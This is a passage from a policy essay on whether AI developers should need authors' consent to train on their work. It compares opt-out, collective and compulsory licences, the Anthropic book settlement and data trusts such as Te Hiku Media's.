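Newton-Rex argues that AI companies should need an owner's permission before training on a work, as does Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025). The Brookings article objects that copyright ordinarily requires the user of a work to ask its owner, and that an opt-out reverses this. Newton-Rex adds that most owners never learn that they can refuse. He cites a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, in which 95% said that AI companies must ask permission. By contrast, only 10% of the members of the music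 library AudioSparx opted out of a training deal with Stability AI.

These figures measure different things. Someone who wants to be asked may still say yes, and the AudioSparx members were deciding about a negotiated deal, not unlicensed scraping. Newton-Rex's better evidence comes from the teaching site Udemy, where many course creators heard about the opt-out only after it had closed.

He also wrote in 2024 that refusing training meant disappearing from search, which is less true now that several companies offer separate controls for search and training. His complaint about effort still holds, because he has published music or writing on more than a dozen sites and would have to opt out on each, and again for everything new. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* supports his point, since it recommends thirteen techniques to publishers that want to refuse.

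The case for opt-out is mostly economic. In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank, Biga (2026) argues that requiring a licence for every item would create so many potential vetoes that nobody could use the data, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. He adds that copyright would still protect authors against a model that reproduces their work. He estimates that unrestricted mining would add €1.2 trillion to EU output by 2035 compared with opt-in, and that opt-out would preserve €942 billion (79%) of this, with the other €258 billion lost because authors could refuse.

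The €942 billion and €258 billion add up to the full €1.2 trillion, so Europe gets none of the gain in Biga's opt-in scenario. That would be reasonable if opt-in stopped Europeans from using capable AI, but they could still use models trained abroad unless the law also kept those out. Such a law is plausible, because Parliament's legal affairs committee proposes in its report to bar models that don't respect EU copyright from the EU market, wherever they were trained. The €1.2 trillion may also cover much more than training. Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation* (2026) gives the same sum as the annual gain from Europe's adoption of generative AI. Biga calls his framework preliminary, and his figure is best read as the cost of an extreme version of opt-in.

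Brookings estimates that the big AI companies have spent about $1 billion on content licences, or 0.1% of the roughly $1 trillion they plan to spend on AI. They could therefore pay more, but that doesn't mean they could find and reach agreement with the people who wrote billions of pages, many of whom left only a username.

The burden on authors looks small compared with Biga's figures. Europe's creative sector has about 8 million people, according to Parliament's report. If each spent ten hours a year registering works, at €25 an hour, the cost would be €2 billion a year. The stronger objection is therefore that the burden is unfair, since authors would do the work and AI companies would get much of the benefit.

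AI agents are also making it cheaper to search for authors. The main problem with opt-in is that most people don't answer. Suppose 20 of 100 authors object to training, and one in ten of those who object and of those who agree acts on their preference, whatever the default. Under opt-out, developers use the work of 18 people who object. Under opt-in, they lose the work of 72 people who would have agreed. Opt-in is then better only if using a work against its author's wishes is more than four times as bad as leaving out one that its author would have offered. If 80 of the 100 object, opt-in is better as long as the unwanted use is more than a quarter as bad as the omission. In general, if a share *p* of authors object, opt-in is better when the unwanted use is more than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times as bad as the omission.

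This suggests that the default should depend on the kind of work. Opt-in suits work by professional musicians and novelists if most of them object to unpaid training, while opt-out suits recipes, bug reports and shop listings, whose authors mostly wouldn't mind.

The calculation also assumes that people are equally likely to act under either rule, which biases it against opt-in. If developers needed permission, they would have good reason to write to authors, simplify the form and offer money, whereas under opt-out nobody profits from reminding authors that they can refuse. But developers would probably approach large publishers first, and if the smallest sources never received an offer, Biga's worry about local languages and archives would be justified.

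An opt-out is fair only if refusing works, and the industry's position on this is awkward. Biga says that an opt-out needs clear, standard, machine-readable reservations. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, also defends the opt-out, but wants it to use established standards such as robots.txt, not "unproven alternatives". *Copyright & AI* (2026), on a CCIA website, reviews seven other tools that the Commission has considered, including Spawning's registry and Liccium's fingerprint system, and finds none of them fit for purpose.

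Many of these criticisms are accurate. Open Future, which supports registries, agrees that Liccium's system isn't yet in use and that Spawning's has no active maintainer. CCIA also fairly complains that the Commission left technology trade associations out of its workshops on the tools. But robots.txt works only for people who control a website, so an illustrator whose pictures circulate on other people's sites can't use it. If developers reject every tool that such people could use, those people have no way to opt out.

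## Collective licences for training

An author can use a registry to refuse training, but not to sell permission for it, so a developer that wants to pay has to deal with each author separately. Radio stations have long avoided a similar problem with songwriters by buying a licence from a collecting society, a body that licenses many rightholders' works together and shares out the fees. Several societies now offer or plan such licences for AI training, and an Indian government committee wants to make one mandatory.

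### How a collective licence works

Imagine a society for food writers with 50,000 members, who have written two million recipes and articles between them.

Each member gives the society a mandate, a contract that authorises it to license certain uses of their work. The mandate needs to mention AI training. A member who joined in 1995 to collect photocopying fees could not have foreseen chatbots, so their contract is poor evidence that they agree to help train one. If the mandate is non-exclusive, members can still license their work themselves.

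The society then offers developers its whole catalogue for one price, which saves them from checking who owns each recipe. The tariff, or price list, may set a flat fee, a fee per work or a share of the developer's revenue. A start-up with no sales would struggle to pay a flat fee but would owe nothing at first under a revenue share, which leaves the society with more of the risk because a developer that never earns anything never pays.

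Suppose a developer pays $6 million for a year. The society keeps 15% ($900,000) for its costs and shares out the remaining $5.1 million, or $2.55 per work. A member with 300 recipes gets $765, and a member with five gets $12.75.

Equal shares pay the same for every recipe, even though some are more useful than others. Radio stations log the songs they play, so a music society can pay the writer of a hit more than the writer of a flop. A log of pretraining would be much less informative, because most documents appear in training only once or a few times. The alternative is to measure how much each work influences the model's output, but people disagree about whether anyone can do that reliably.

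### Who can say no

Collective licences differ in whom they bind. Legal scholars often describe the difference using terms that Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed introduced in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, nobody may take something unless its owner agrees to a price. Under a liability rule, others may take it without the owner's agreement if they pay a price set by a court or another outsider. A homeowner can normally refuse any buyer, but when the state needs her land for a road, she has only a right to be paid.

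Calabresi and Melamed explained the appeal of liability rules with the example of a town whose 100,000 residents would each pay $100, or $10 million in total, to turn some land into a park. The land has 1,000 owners who each value their plot at $8,000, so the town could buy it all for $8 million. But if every owner knows that the town wants the whole site, each has a reason to hold out for more, and the purchase may fail. Compulsory purchase at $8,000 a plot would get the park built, though it would also take the plot of any owner who would not have sold for $50,000.

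Web text doesn't fit this example well, because a developer can do without any particular page, so no single author can hold up training by demanding too high a price. The obstacle is instead the cost of finding a huge number of authors and asking their permission. That cost is a good reason to pay them at a standard rate, but a much weaker reason to override the few who have explicitly refused.

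| Licence | Authors who joined the society | Authors who never joined | The society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Can leave | Keep full control, because the licence doesn't cover them | Can turn a developer down |
| Extended | Can leave | Must opt out, or the licence covers them | Can turn a developer down |
| Compulsory | Cannot refuse | Cannot refuse | Cannot refuse, and usually doesn't set the price |

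A voluntary licence keeps the property rule and lets a collecting society exercise its members' rights for them. A compulsory licence is a liability rule. An extended collective licence, which Nordic countries introduced for broadcasting in the 1960s, works as a property rule for authors who hear about it in time to opt out and as a liability rule for everyone else.

### The voluntary licences on offer

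In the UK, the Copyright Licensing Agency, which licenses copying from books, journals and magazines, is developing a licence that lets developers use text for training, for fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and for answering users' questions. It planned to launch the licence in the third quarter of 2025 but later gave 2026 as the date. Publishers have to opt in, and *AI and Publishing*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, describes the scheme as an addition to direct deals. Developers who pay the fee would also get access to an online store of the licensed works, according to Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme*. Access to clean files gives developers a reason to pay even in countries where they may scrape for free.

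Serena Dederding, the CLA's general counsel, told a UK Parliament committee that direct deals tend to be between the larger AI developers and the larger publishers, and that many creators cannot yet reach that market. No AI company would pay a lawyer to negotiate with a small poetry press, for example, but the press could join a collective scheme by ticking a box.

Sweden's collecting society for music, STIM, launched its AI licence in September 2025. STIM represents about 100,000 artists, but the licence covers only those who opt in. RouteNote, a music distributor, quotes STIM as saying that "only a limited number of works" are included. According to CDO Magazine, AI companies pay licence fees and a share of revenue, and artists receive some money upfront when a company trains on their music. The first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs.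 Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden's STIM has launched the world's first AI license* reports that any AI company that meets STIM's criteria can apply.

STIM's scheme depends on software from another start-up, Sureel, to estimate how much each song influenced a piece of generated music. CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, from the international confederation of collecting societies, presents the software as a way to trace every output back to the human works behind it. India's government committee was much more sceptical. Its working paper for the country's industry department, DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), cites American copyright scholars who knew of no attribution technique that works for complex generative models. The two positions are compatible if Sureel's method works for a music generator trained on a small, labelled catalogue.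 Even then, it might not work for a language model trained on trillions of words, where thousands of pages contain nearly the same sentence.

The German society GEMA, which sued the music generator Suno, wants to charge for more than training. GEMA's *Two components* argues that creators should also share in the value of the music that AI systems generate. This would help because a developer who owes only a one-off training fee could sell competing songs for years without paying more.

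Really Simple Licensing (RSL) gives websites a machine-readable format for stating their terms and a non-profit body, the RSL Collective, that negotiates for them. Tech Edition (2025) explains that a site can offer its pages for free or charge a subscription, a fee per crawl, or a fee each time an AI system uses its content in an answer. According to Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL's AI content*, RSL's members included Yahoo, Reddit, Medium and Quora from the start, and it had more than 50 partners by late 2025.

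In *Written evidence (AIC0023)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, RSL Collective says its format lets sites stay in search results while reserving or selling other uses. *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026), from WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, quotes the collective's April 2026 pitch to AI companies that they could make one deal instead of 100,000. Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which carry much of the web's traffic, had agreed to use the format to check crawlers.

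Publishers are easier to persuade to join RSL than developers. The partnerships are non-exclusive, so a publisher gives up nothing by joining, whereas developers would have to start paying for pages that they can often copy lawfully for free. The partners RSL has announced are publishers, platforms and network companies. Every voluntary licence faces the same problem of persuading developers to pay. Authors' consent is real because they can stay out, but developers may lose nothing by ignoring the scheme.

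### Extended licences and authors who say nothing

An extended licence would cover far more text, because it includes authors who never joined a collecting society. According to DPIIT's paper, the US Copyright Office has suggested it as a fallback for AI training and prefers it to a compulsory licence, whose fixed rates are hard to undo. Spain's culture ministry drafted such a licence in late 2024 and withdrew it a few months later after artists objected. The main difficulty is whether an author's silence can count as permission, a question courts considered long before it arose for AI training.

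In 2012 France passed a law to bring back books published before 2001 that were no longer on sale. The national library listed them in a public database, and if nobody objected within six months, a collecting society could license digital editions. Two authors, Marc Soulier and Sara Doke, challenged the scheme, and in November 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in their favour (case C-301/15). The court accepted that authors can consent implicitly, but only if they have actually been informed of the planned use and of how to stop it. The French law did nothing to ensure that each author heard about the listing. Some might not have known, so their failure to object was not evidence that they agreed.

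EU lawmakers later got around this ruling with Article 12 of the 2019 copyright directive. It lets member states create extended licences if the society represents enough rightholders, treats non-members equally, lets them opt out easily at any time and publicises the scheme. The society need not notify each rightholder individually. An extended licence can therefore be lawful even if many authors have never heard of it, because its authority comes from the statute rather than their agreement. The text and data mining exception similarly avoids the Soulier and Doke test, because it removes the need for permission.

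An American judge considered the same issue in the dispute over Google Books. Google had scanned more than 12 million library books without asking, and authors and publishers sued. Under the proposed settlement, Google would have paid $125 million and gained the right to sell access to out-of-print books, with 63% of the revenue going to rightholders. The settlement would also have covered authors who did nothing.

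Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011. The lawsuit concerned scanning and short extracts, but the settlement would have let Google sell entire books, including those of owners who had never come forward. About 6,800 class members had opted out, which Chin considered an extremely high number, and he suggested that an opt-in version would answer many of the objections. The parties never produced one that a court approved. Google later won the case on fair use, so it could go on scanning books and showing extracts without paying. Authors could still refuse to let Google sell their books, which mattered most to them, but they lost the payments they would have received for scanning and extracts.

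### India's compulsory licence

In December 2025, a majority of India's committee recommended removing rightholders' veto altogether, so that developers could train on any work they had accessed lawfully. The content companies the committee consulted unanimously wanted voluntary licences, while most technology companies wanted to train for free. Under the proposed licence, a developer could not bypass a paywall, but would need no further permission after paying for access.

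In exchange, developers would pay a percentage of their gross global revenue to a new central body, which would divide the money between classes of work, such as text and music, according to what each developer said it had trained on. A society for each class would then distribute its share. Authors would have to register their works but would not have to join a society. A committee appointed by the government would set the percentage and review it every three years, and anyone affected could challenge it in court. Companies already earning money from models trained on copyrighted works would also owe the fee, so that newcomers would not bear a cost that established developers had avoided.

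The working paper proposes no percentage. It mentions an earlier Indian case in which radio stations had to pay 2% of their advertising revenue to music owners. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would owe $400 million at that rate.

DPIIT's committee rejected extended licences. It feared that societies would demand excessive fees, which would hurt start-ups most, and that developers would fall back on whatever free text they could find, making their models more biased. It also pointed out that many Indian creators work in fields that have no society. Its reasoning about fees is weak, since a tribunal could cap them without taking away the author's right to opt out. The lack of societies is also a problem for the committee's own plan, because the government would nominate people to speak for those fields until societies exist, so a blogger would be represented by someone she didn't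 choose.

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out. SFLC.in, a digital rights group, objects in its *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* that the plan forces creators to take part in AI training and ignores open licences. Many programmers publish code for free on condition that anyone who builds on it shares the result in the same way. A royalty doesn't compensate them when that condition is ignored, because they never asked for money.

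The proposal has stalled. The committee had promised a second paper, on who owns AI-generated works, by February 2026. In October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the second paper had not been prepared. By then the Delhi High Court had provisionally ruled that OpenAI's training was fair dealing. Thyagarajan notes that the committee had left open whether existing law already allowed training. If the ruling is upheld on appeal, developers would have little reason to support a law that charges them for training they can do for free, though the Indian parliament could still pass one.

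### Finding and paying half a million authors

The largest test so far of paying authors is a 2025 legal settlement, in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books. The settlement covers 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each before legal fees, and authors often split the payment with their publishers.

By the deadline of 30 March 2026, people had claimed payment for 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, reports 350 valid opt-out requests covering 1,802 works. She gives this as 0.03% of the works, but it is 0.37%. The owners of the remaining works, about 40,000, neither claimed nor opted out, so they lost their right to sue over the piracy and received nothing.

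These figures show that a developer can find and pay authors for hundreds of thousands of books in under a year. But the list covered only the easiest cases among the more than seven million pirated copies. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifier and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office, so nearly every work on the list had a known owner, and many had a publisher with a legal department. An expected payment of about $3,000 also gave people a good reason to fill in a form. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) reports that the most substantial objections came from people outside the class, and that the judge declined to consider them.

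According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, *Bartz, et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, if one owner of a book opted it out of the settlement, its other owners could not receive any payment either. An author who wanted to sue could therefore cost her publisher its share.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the Anthropic settlement final approval in July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections. Several people have appealed, according to *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) on Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about the publishing business. Anthropic is paying in instalments, the last due in September 2027.

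The settlement covers claims about past copying up to 25 August 2025. It requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and does not license future training, so the high claim rate is weak evidence of whether these authors would license their books. The comparison with Google Books suggests that owners may be more willing to accept money for past copying than to license future use. About 6,800 class members opted out of the Google Books settlement, which would have licensed future sales of their books. The Anthropic settlement, which let owners take compensation and keep their rights, received only 350 valid opt-out requests.

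### Sharing the same money across the web

The settlement would look very different if the same $1.5 billion had to cover ordinary web pages.

| Who shares $1.5 billion | Number of shares | Each share |
|---|---|---|
| Books in the Anthropic settlement | 482,460 | $3,109 |
| Websites, at 65 pages each for a billion pages | About 15 million | $100 |
| A billion web pages | 1 billion | $1.50 |
| Documents left in Olmo 3's web data | 9.7 billion | $0.15 |

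A page is much shorter than a book, so some of the gap is reasonable. If a typical book on the list has 90,000 words, the settlement paid about 3.5 cents a word. At that rate, a 500-word page would earn about $17 and a billion such pages would cost $17 billion. But this is not a market price, because Anthropic was settling a piracy claim in the United States, where courts can award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. A page that anyone may read for free would sell for much less.

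If checking an author's identity and sending the money costs $5, paying the sister her $1.50 would cost the society more than she would receive. It would have to set a minimum payment, which would exclude most people who wrote only a few posts. Paying website operators is practical at $100 each, and a large forum would get far more than that. But the forum company wrote very little of the text on its site, and it would have no obligation to pass the money on to the people who did.

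Registration, as in India's plan, would raise each payment because fewer people would share the money. Suppose a developer owes $400 million for a billion works. If every author registers, each work earns 40 cents. If the authors of only ten million works register, each of those works earns $40. Those authors would mostly be professionals who know how to register, and they would also collect the money for the use of the other 990 million works.

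Registration does not change what the developer pays for creative work. DPIIT cites a study for the European Parliament that recommends setting royalties at the lowest level that keeps creators producing new work. On this view, the money should go mainly to people who would otherwise stop, such as reporters and novelists, and the sister doesn't need $1.50 to keep posting on a forum. This is a good argument about incentives, but it doesn't justify using her post if she objects.

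### Whether publishers can bargain

News publishers have mostly had to choose between signing deals and suing, according to the Reuters Institute, an Oxford research centre for journalism. In his November opinion on Google's chatbot, Advocate General Szpunar thought that publishers have a strong bargaining position if they can block scraping and sue when a chatbot's answers copy their articles, because chatbots need articles to answer questions about the news.

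Schrepel (2026), a competition law scholar, disagrees in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. He argues that bargaining strength depends on what each side loses if the talks fail. A publisher that blocks Google's bots may disappear from search results, a risk that Szpunar mentions elsewhere in the same opinion, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can rely on another. Schrepel also points out that the opinion cites none of the five competition authorities that have examined this market since 2020.

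His objection is strongest for chatbots that fetch the news. Google already lets sites refuse training without losing their place in ordinary search results. A newspaper is still in a weak position on training, because its archive is one of thousands that cover similar events.

A collecting society can get rights holders a higher price by bargaining for them together. Suppose a developer would lose only $10,000 if one of 1,000 newspapers withheld its archive, but $100 million if they all did. If each negotiation splits the amount at stake equally, newspapers that bargain alone get $5,000 each, and newspapers that bargain together get $50,000 each. The advantage disappears if members keep selling separately, as RSL's non-exclusive partnerships allow, or if enough newspapers stay outside. It also disappears where the law lets developers train without permission, since newspapers can't stop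 them from copying public archives.

DPIIT's committee feared the opposite, that a society strong enough to get a good price could also shut start-ups out. In music, outside bodies have settled licensing disputes for decades. The UK has a Copyright Tribunal, and in the US federal judges set the fees of the two largest songwriters' societies when the societies and broadcasters can't agree. If a tribunal did the same for AI, an author would lose control over the price but could still leave the society, which is a much smaller loss than having no right to refuse.

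### People whom a licence leaves out

Collective licences suit people who write for a living. Nobody runs a collecting society for people who post on forums, and one that represented them would have trouble justifying its running costs. The platforms that joined RSL include Reddit, Quora and Medium, which mostly host text written by their users. A deal with RSL could bring these companies a good income without giving users a choice about whether their writing is used for training.

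Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) raises a broader version of this complaint. It welcomes charging developers when they earn money instead of requiring permission for training, but objects that the payments would go only to rightholders, when AI affects a much wider ecosystem. One reply is to accept that 40 cents compensates no one and to spend the unclaimed money on things that many web authors value, such as encyclopaedias, archives and local news. Such a fund would be a tax with a good purpose. It would be fairer to unpaid authors than giving their share to professionals, and it could be justified without claiming that anyone had consented.

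Paying the sister resolves nothing for her brother, who owns no copyright in her post. In principle, privacy law still protects him after a developer buys a licence, but SFLC.in complains that India's plan contains no safeguards for personality rights, which cover the use of a person's name and likeness. Calabresi and Melamed's remaining category, inalienability, fits his position better than a property rule or a liability rule. It covers things that the law forbids people to sell even to a willing buyer, such as a kidney in most countries. An inalienability rule would stop the sister from licensing the details of her brother's illness.

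Supporters of licensing can answer that licensed text is safer for people like him than scraped text. Publishers employ editors and lawyers, so a catalogue of books and journals will describe the illnesses of fewer private people than a crawl of the web, and a society could leave out memoirs that name living relatives. This is a fair point about the CLA's licence, but it doesn't apply to a forum that sells its archive, where nobody has checked the stories and the names in them are part of what the developer buys. To protect the brother, a licensing body would need a mandate from the people the data describes, which collecting societies don't have.

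## Data trusts and other bodies that decide for their members

A data trust would get its mandate from the people whom the data describes, rather than from people who own works, as a collecting society does, so someone like the brother could join one. It holds rights over its members' data and must by law act in their interest. The best-known proposal is *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), by the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence. They wrote about medical records, loyalty cards and social media, not language models, but they started from the same problem as Solove, that nobody can deal alone with every organisation that holds data about them.

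### How a data trust would work

In a trust, a trustee holds something valuable and must manage it for someone else's benefit. Delacroix and Lawrence trace the arrangement to 14th-century England, where the common law gave returning crusaders no way to recover land they had put in another man's name, but the courts of equity did.

Members of a data trust would hand over rights over their data, and not necessarily the data. The GDPR lets people see the data an organisation holds about them, move some of it elsewhere and sometimes have it erased. Few people use these rights. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations reported that they had never received a request for access. If 500,000 people assigned their rights to the same trustees, the trustees could request all of the members' data from a company, offer it to a hospital that accepted the trust's terms, and require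 any company that broke those terms to erase its copy.

The trustees would owe members a fiduciary duty, which is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. They could draw a salary but could not profit from the data, and if a member sued, the trustees would have to prove that they had acted properly. The law professor Jack Balkin has suggested that technology companies could accept fiduciary duties towards their own users. Delacroix and Lawrence reject this because such a company would also have to make money for its shareholders from the same data. They compare the company to a doctor who earns commission on the drugs she prescribes.

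They want many trusts with different terms. One might give medical researchers free access, another might sell to the highest bidder, and a third might share as little as possible. Members could switch between them. A patient could decide whether to share her data for research while she was well, instead of reading a consent form while waiting for a diagnosis.

A trust is mainly meant to help with the fourth of the six conditions, the effort of refusing. Suppose the million people who would spend ten million hours objecting to 30 developers instead spent 20 minutes each choosing a trust, and its staff spent 40 hours on each developer. The total would fall to about 335,000 hours, including 1,200 hours of staff time. Trustees could also hire people to find out who is training on what and to judge the risks. Members would then need to foresee only how their trustees would decide, much as UK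 Biobank donors do. A trust would have less influence over whether developers obey, although it could better afford to investigate and sue.

### Which rights people can hand over

In 2019, lawyers commissioned by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, concluded that trust law could not apply because data is not property. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust holds rights. When a solicitor keeps a client's money in the bank, for example, she holds her right to be paid by the bank in trust for the client.

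This reply is convincing, but it leaves open whether people may assign their data rights to somebody else. Article 80 of the GDPR lets them authorise a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court for them. It doesn't mention access, portability (the right to move data) or erasure, and Delacroix and Lawrence accept that legislators would have to add these. EU legislators have been wary of the idea. While the European Parliament was considering a new law on data sharing, one of its committees wrote that companies handling personal data for people "cannot and should not substitute data subjects".

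These rights are also weak against scrapers. Portability covers only data that people provided themselves and that a company processes based on consent or a contract. Developers who scrape the web rely on legitimate interests, so trustees could not use portability against them. A developer with overriding reasons may also refuse erasure. The right to object would be more useful, since a trust could in principle object for all its members at once. The trust would still have to give each developer enough information to find its members in the data.

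### Cooperatives, intermediaries and guardians

According to the Open Data Institute's *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people?*, people sometimes use the same term for different approaches. These bodies differ mainly in who decides about each use of the data.

| Body | Who decides about a use | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees, within the trust's terms | Undivided loyalty to members |
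| Data cooperative | Members, by vote or one by one | To follow its rules and its members' votes |
| EU data intermediation service | Each person or company with data to share | Neutrality between the two sides |
| EU data altruism organisation | Each donor | To use donations only for the public interest |
| Te Hiku Media | The organisation, for the tribes that own it | Guardianship under Māori custom |

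A data cooperative belongs to its members, who usually have one vote each. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data, lets each account holder choose which research projects may use their records. This preserves individual consent but leaves each person much of the work a trust would do for them. Delacroix and Lawrence note that trustees might have to consult members continuously, which would make a trust resemble a cooperative with stricter duties on those in charge.

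The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 created the two kinds of EU body in the table. The European Commission says that intermediation services may charge for connecting people who have data with people who want it, but cannot sell the data or build their own products from it. Data altruism organisations collect donated data for purposes such as medical research. They must be non-profit and obtain consent that donors can revoke, according to datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal.

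Te Hiku Media's authority comes from a people rather than from contracts with individuals. It is a charitable broadcaster and technology organisation that belongs collectively to five *iwi* (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku Media trains speech models on about 1,000 hours of Māori recordings, all contributed with full consent. Contributors keep ownership of their recordings. The organisation's licence, named after *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance. Te Hiku Media also forbids users of its transcription tool from building Māori datasets or language models with it.

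One of The Spinoff's interviewees regards individual ownership of data as a European idea, because many people hold the knowledge of a family or tribe. On that view, one speaker's agreement could never be enough. The adviser Karaitiana Taiuru thinks that even the existing licences rest on European assumptions. In *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (2021), Taiuru proposes five replacements that build on Te Hiku's licence.

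### What these bodies have done so far

The ODI ran three pilots with the UK government's support in early 2019, but they produced only reports and no working trusts. The pilots covered images and sound recordings for fighting the illegal wildlife trade, food waste figures from manufacturers and retailers, and parking and energy data in the London borough of Greenwich. Most of this data belonged to organisations rather than individuals.

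The Data Trusts Initiative (2021), a research programme that Delacroix and Lawrence helped to lead, uses their definition. It later funded three pilots, for a Scottish study of mothers and babies, the town of Brixham in Devon, and patients of family doctors. There was demand for the last of these, since more than a million people in England had opted out of sharing their doctors' records in a single month of 2021. None of the six pilots set out to bargain with developers of language models, and there appear to be no published figures for data that any of them licensed or withheld.

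The European Commission's register lists 33 intermediation services in eight countries, 22 of them in France and the Netherlands. It does not report how many users or transactions they have. Two of the French services have "DataTrust" in their names, although the Act does not make them trusts in the legal sense.

There are even fewer data altruism organisations. In February 2026 an Irish project that collects data on energy tariffs and usage became the fourth in the EU, according to the Law Society Gazette's *CCPC registers first ‘data-altruism’ body* (2026). The Commission has abandoned a planned rulebook for them because of low uptake, according to MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake*.

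The low numbers may partly reflect the rules for intermediaries, which a 2026 text from the Council of the EU describes as "overly stringent". The Commission's reform proposals would make registration voluntary. The digital rights group EDRi objects in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that this would weaken the link between the official label and enforceable safeguards.

The Mozilla Data Collective comes closer to the market for training data. The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, launched it in November 2025 as an extension of Common Voice, a project in which volunteers record speech. Communities can sell datasets and set the terms of use, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective Redefines How AI Data Is Created* (2025). Owners keep their whole fee and buyers pay the platform 5% on top, Axios reported in *Mozilla establishes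 AI data-sharing collective* (2025). According to the Mozilla Foundation (2026), the collective became a separate British organisation in May 2026 and began letting owners approve or reject each request for access, but its payment system was still to come.

The Mozilla Data Collective, which offers more than 470 datasets, lets whoever uploads a dataset set the conditions for its use. If a university uploads recordings of 300 villagers, the platform will enforce the university's conditions, and the villagers will depend on what the university promised them. The collective's public materials give no stable count of providers or transactions, according to *Mozilla Data Collective*, an entry in a catalogue of data licences. There is also no published number of requests that owners have refused. The collective's founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that it does not necessarily aim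 to compete directly with the large data brokers.

Te Hiku has the clearest record of refusal. Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* reports that large technology companies offered to buy Te Hiku's language data after it built a speech recognition system, and that it turned them down. No data trust in Delacroix and Lawrence's sense has a public record of supplying or refusing data for training a large model.

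### What a trust can't withhold

Te Hiku could refuse because it controlled the recordings. Its refusal kept the archive from other companies, but could not stop them from training models on Māori audio from other sources. OpenAI built Whisper, a speech recognition model that handles Māori, by training on audio from the internet. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to the organisation's criticism of Whisper as a further case of colonisation.

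This limit applies to some of the Mozilla Data Collective's own datasets. One is a collection of public-domain Japanese speech that is also on GitHub, so a developer who dislikes the platform's conditions can get the recordings there.

Suppose a trust's members have written forum posts that are worth $1 million to a developer, and 90% of them are on public pages that the developer can legally copy. The trust can charge for the other 10%, and perhaps for clean files and accurate labels, but the developer has no reason to pay $1 million. A trust would be in a much stronger bargaining position with medical records, private messages or people's conversations with chatbots, which a crawler can't reach.

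*Can data collectives help strengthen vulnerable cultures in the face of AI?*, a blog post, is more hopeful about bargaining. It argues that if a community licenses its data to public-interest developers, large companies must either negotiate for it or offer a worse product than their rivals. This could work for a language with few recordings online, but it is unlikely to work for English accounts of family drinking, because the web has so many of them.

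Even if a trust protects its members' records, it can't stop non-members from revealing information about them. One sibling's disclosure can expose the other, and non-members' data can reveal general patterns that also apply to members. Suppose 99% of a million people join a trust that refuses all sharing, and the remaining 10,000 sell their data. If two traits have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of an estimate from those 10,000 people is about (1 − 0.5²) ÷ √10,000, or 0.0075. A company could estimate the correlation to within about 0.015, or two standard errors, provided that the sellers resemble everyone else. If it knew one of the traits for a member of the trust, it could use the correlation to help predict the other.

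Delacroix and Lawrence recognise a similar problem with genetic data, because one person's genome reveals facts about relatives. They suggest a family trust, in which a person entrusts their data for the benefit of their children or other relatives. In the forum example, the sister would hand over control of her post, and the trustees would have to consider her brother's interests. This would protect him better than her consent alone, but only if she chose to set up the trust.

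### Viljoen's case for democratic decisions

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that the failure to account for other people has a more basic cause than the design of any particular trust. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), she distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the horizontal relations between that person and others who share relevant features. Privacy law mostly regulates the vertical relation, but companies get much of the value of data from the horizontal ones, as Target did from its baby shower registry.

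In Viljoen's main example, a company collects photographs of tattoos from people looking for design ideas. The authorities use the resulting software to decide that another man's tattoos mark him as a gang member, and they detain him. The people who supplied the photographs may have agreed and even been paid. Better consent or a higher price would not help the detained man, because he was not part of the transaction.

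She concludes that institutions representing everyone affected, rather than individuals, should decide which data to collect and for what purposes, as democracies decide other questions in which people's interests conflict. These institutions could forbid a use that every data supplier agrees to, or collect data that some people would rather withhold, as a census already does.

Her argument is strong against a trust that sells its members' data, since the trustees' undivided loyalty to members gives them no duty to outsiders. It is harder to apply to pretraining, where the affected group may be everyone who uses the web and no institution represents that group. A national parliament could decide for its own country, but crawlers collect pages from every country.

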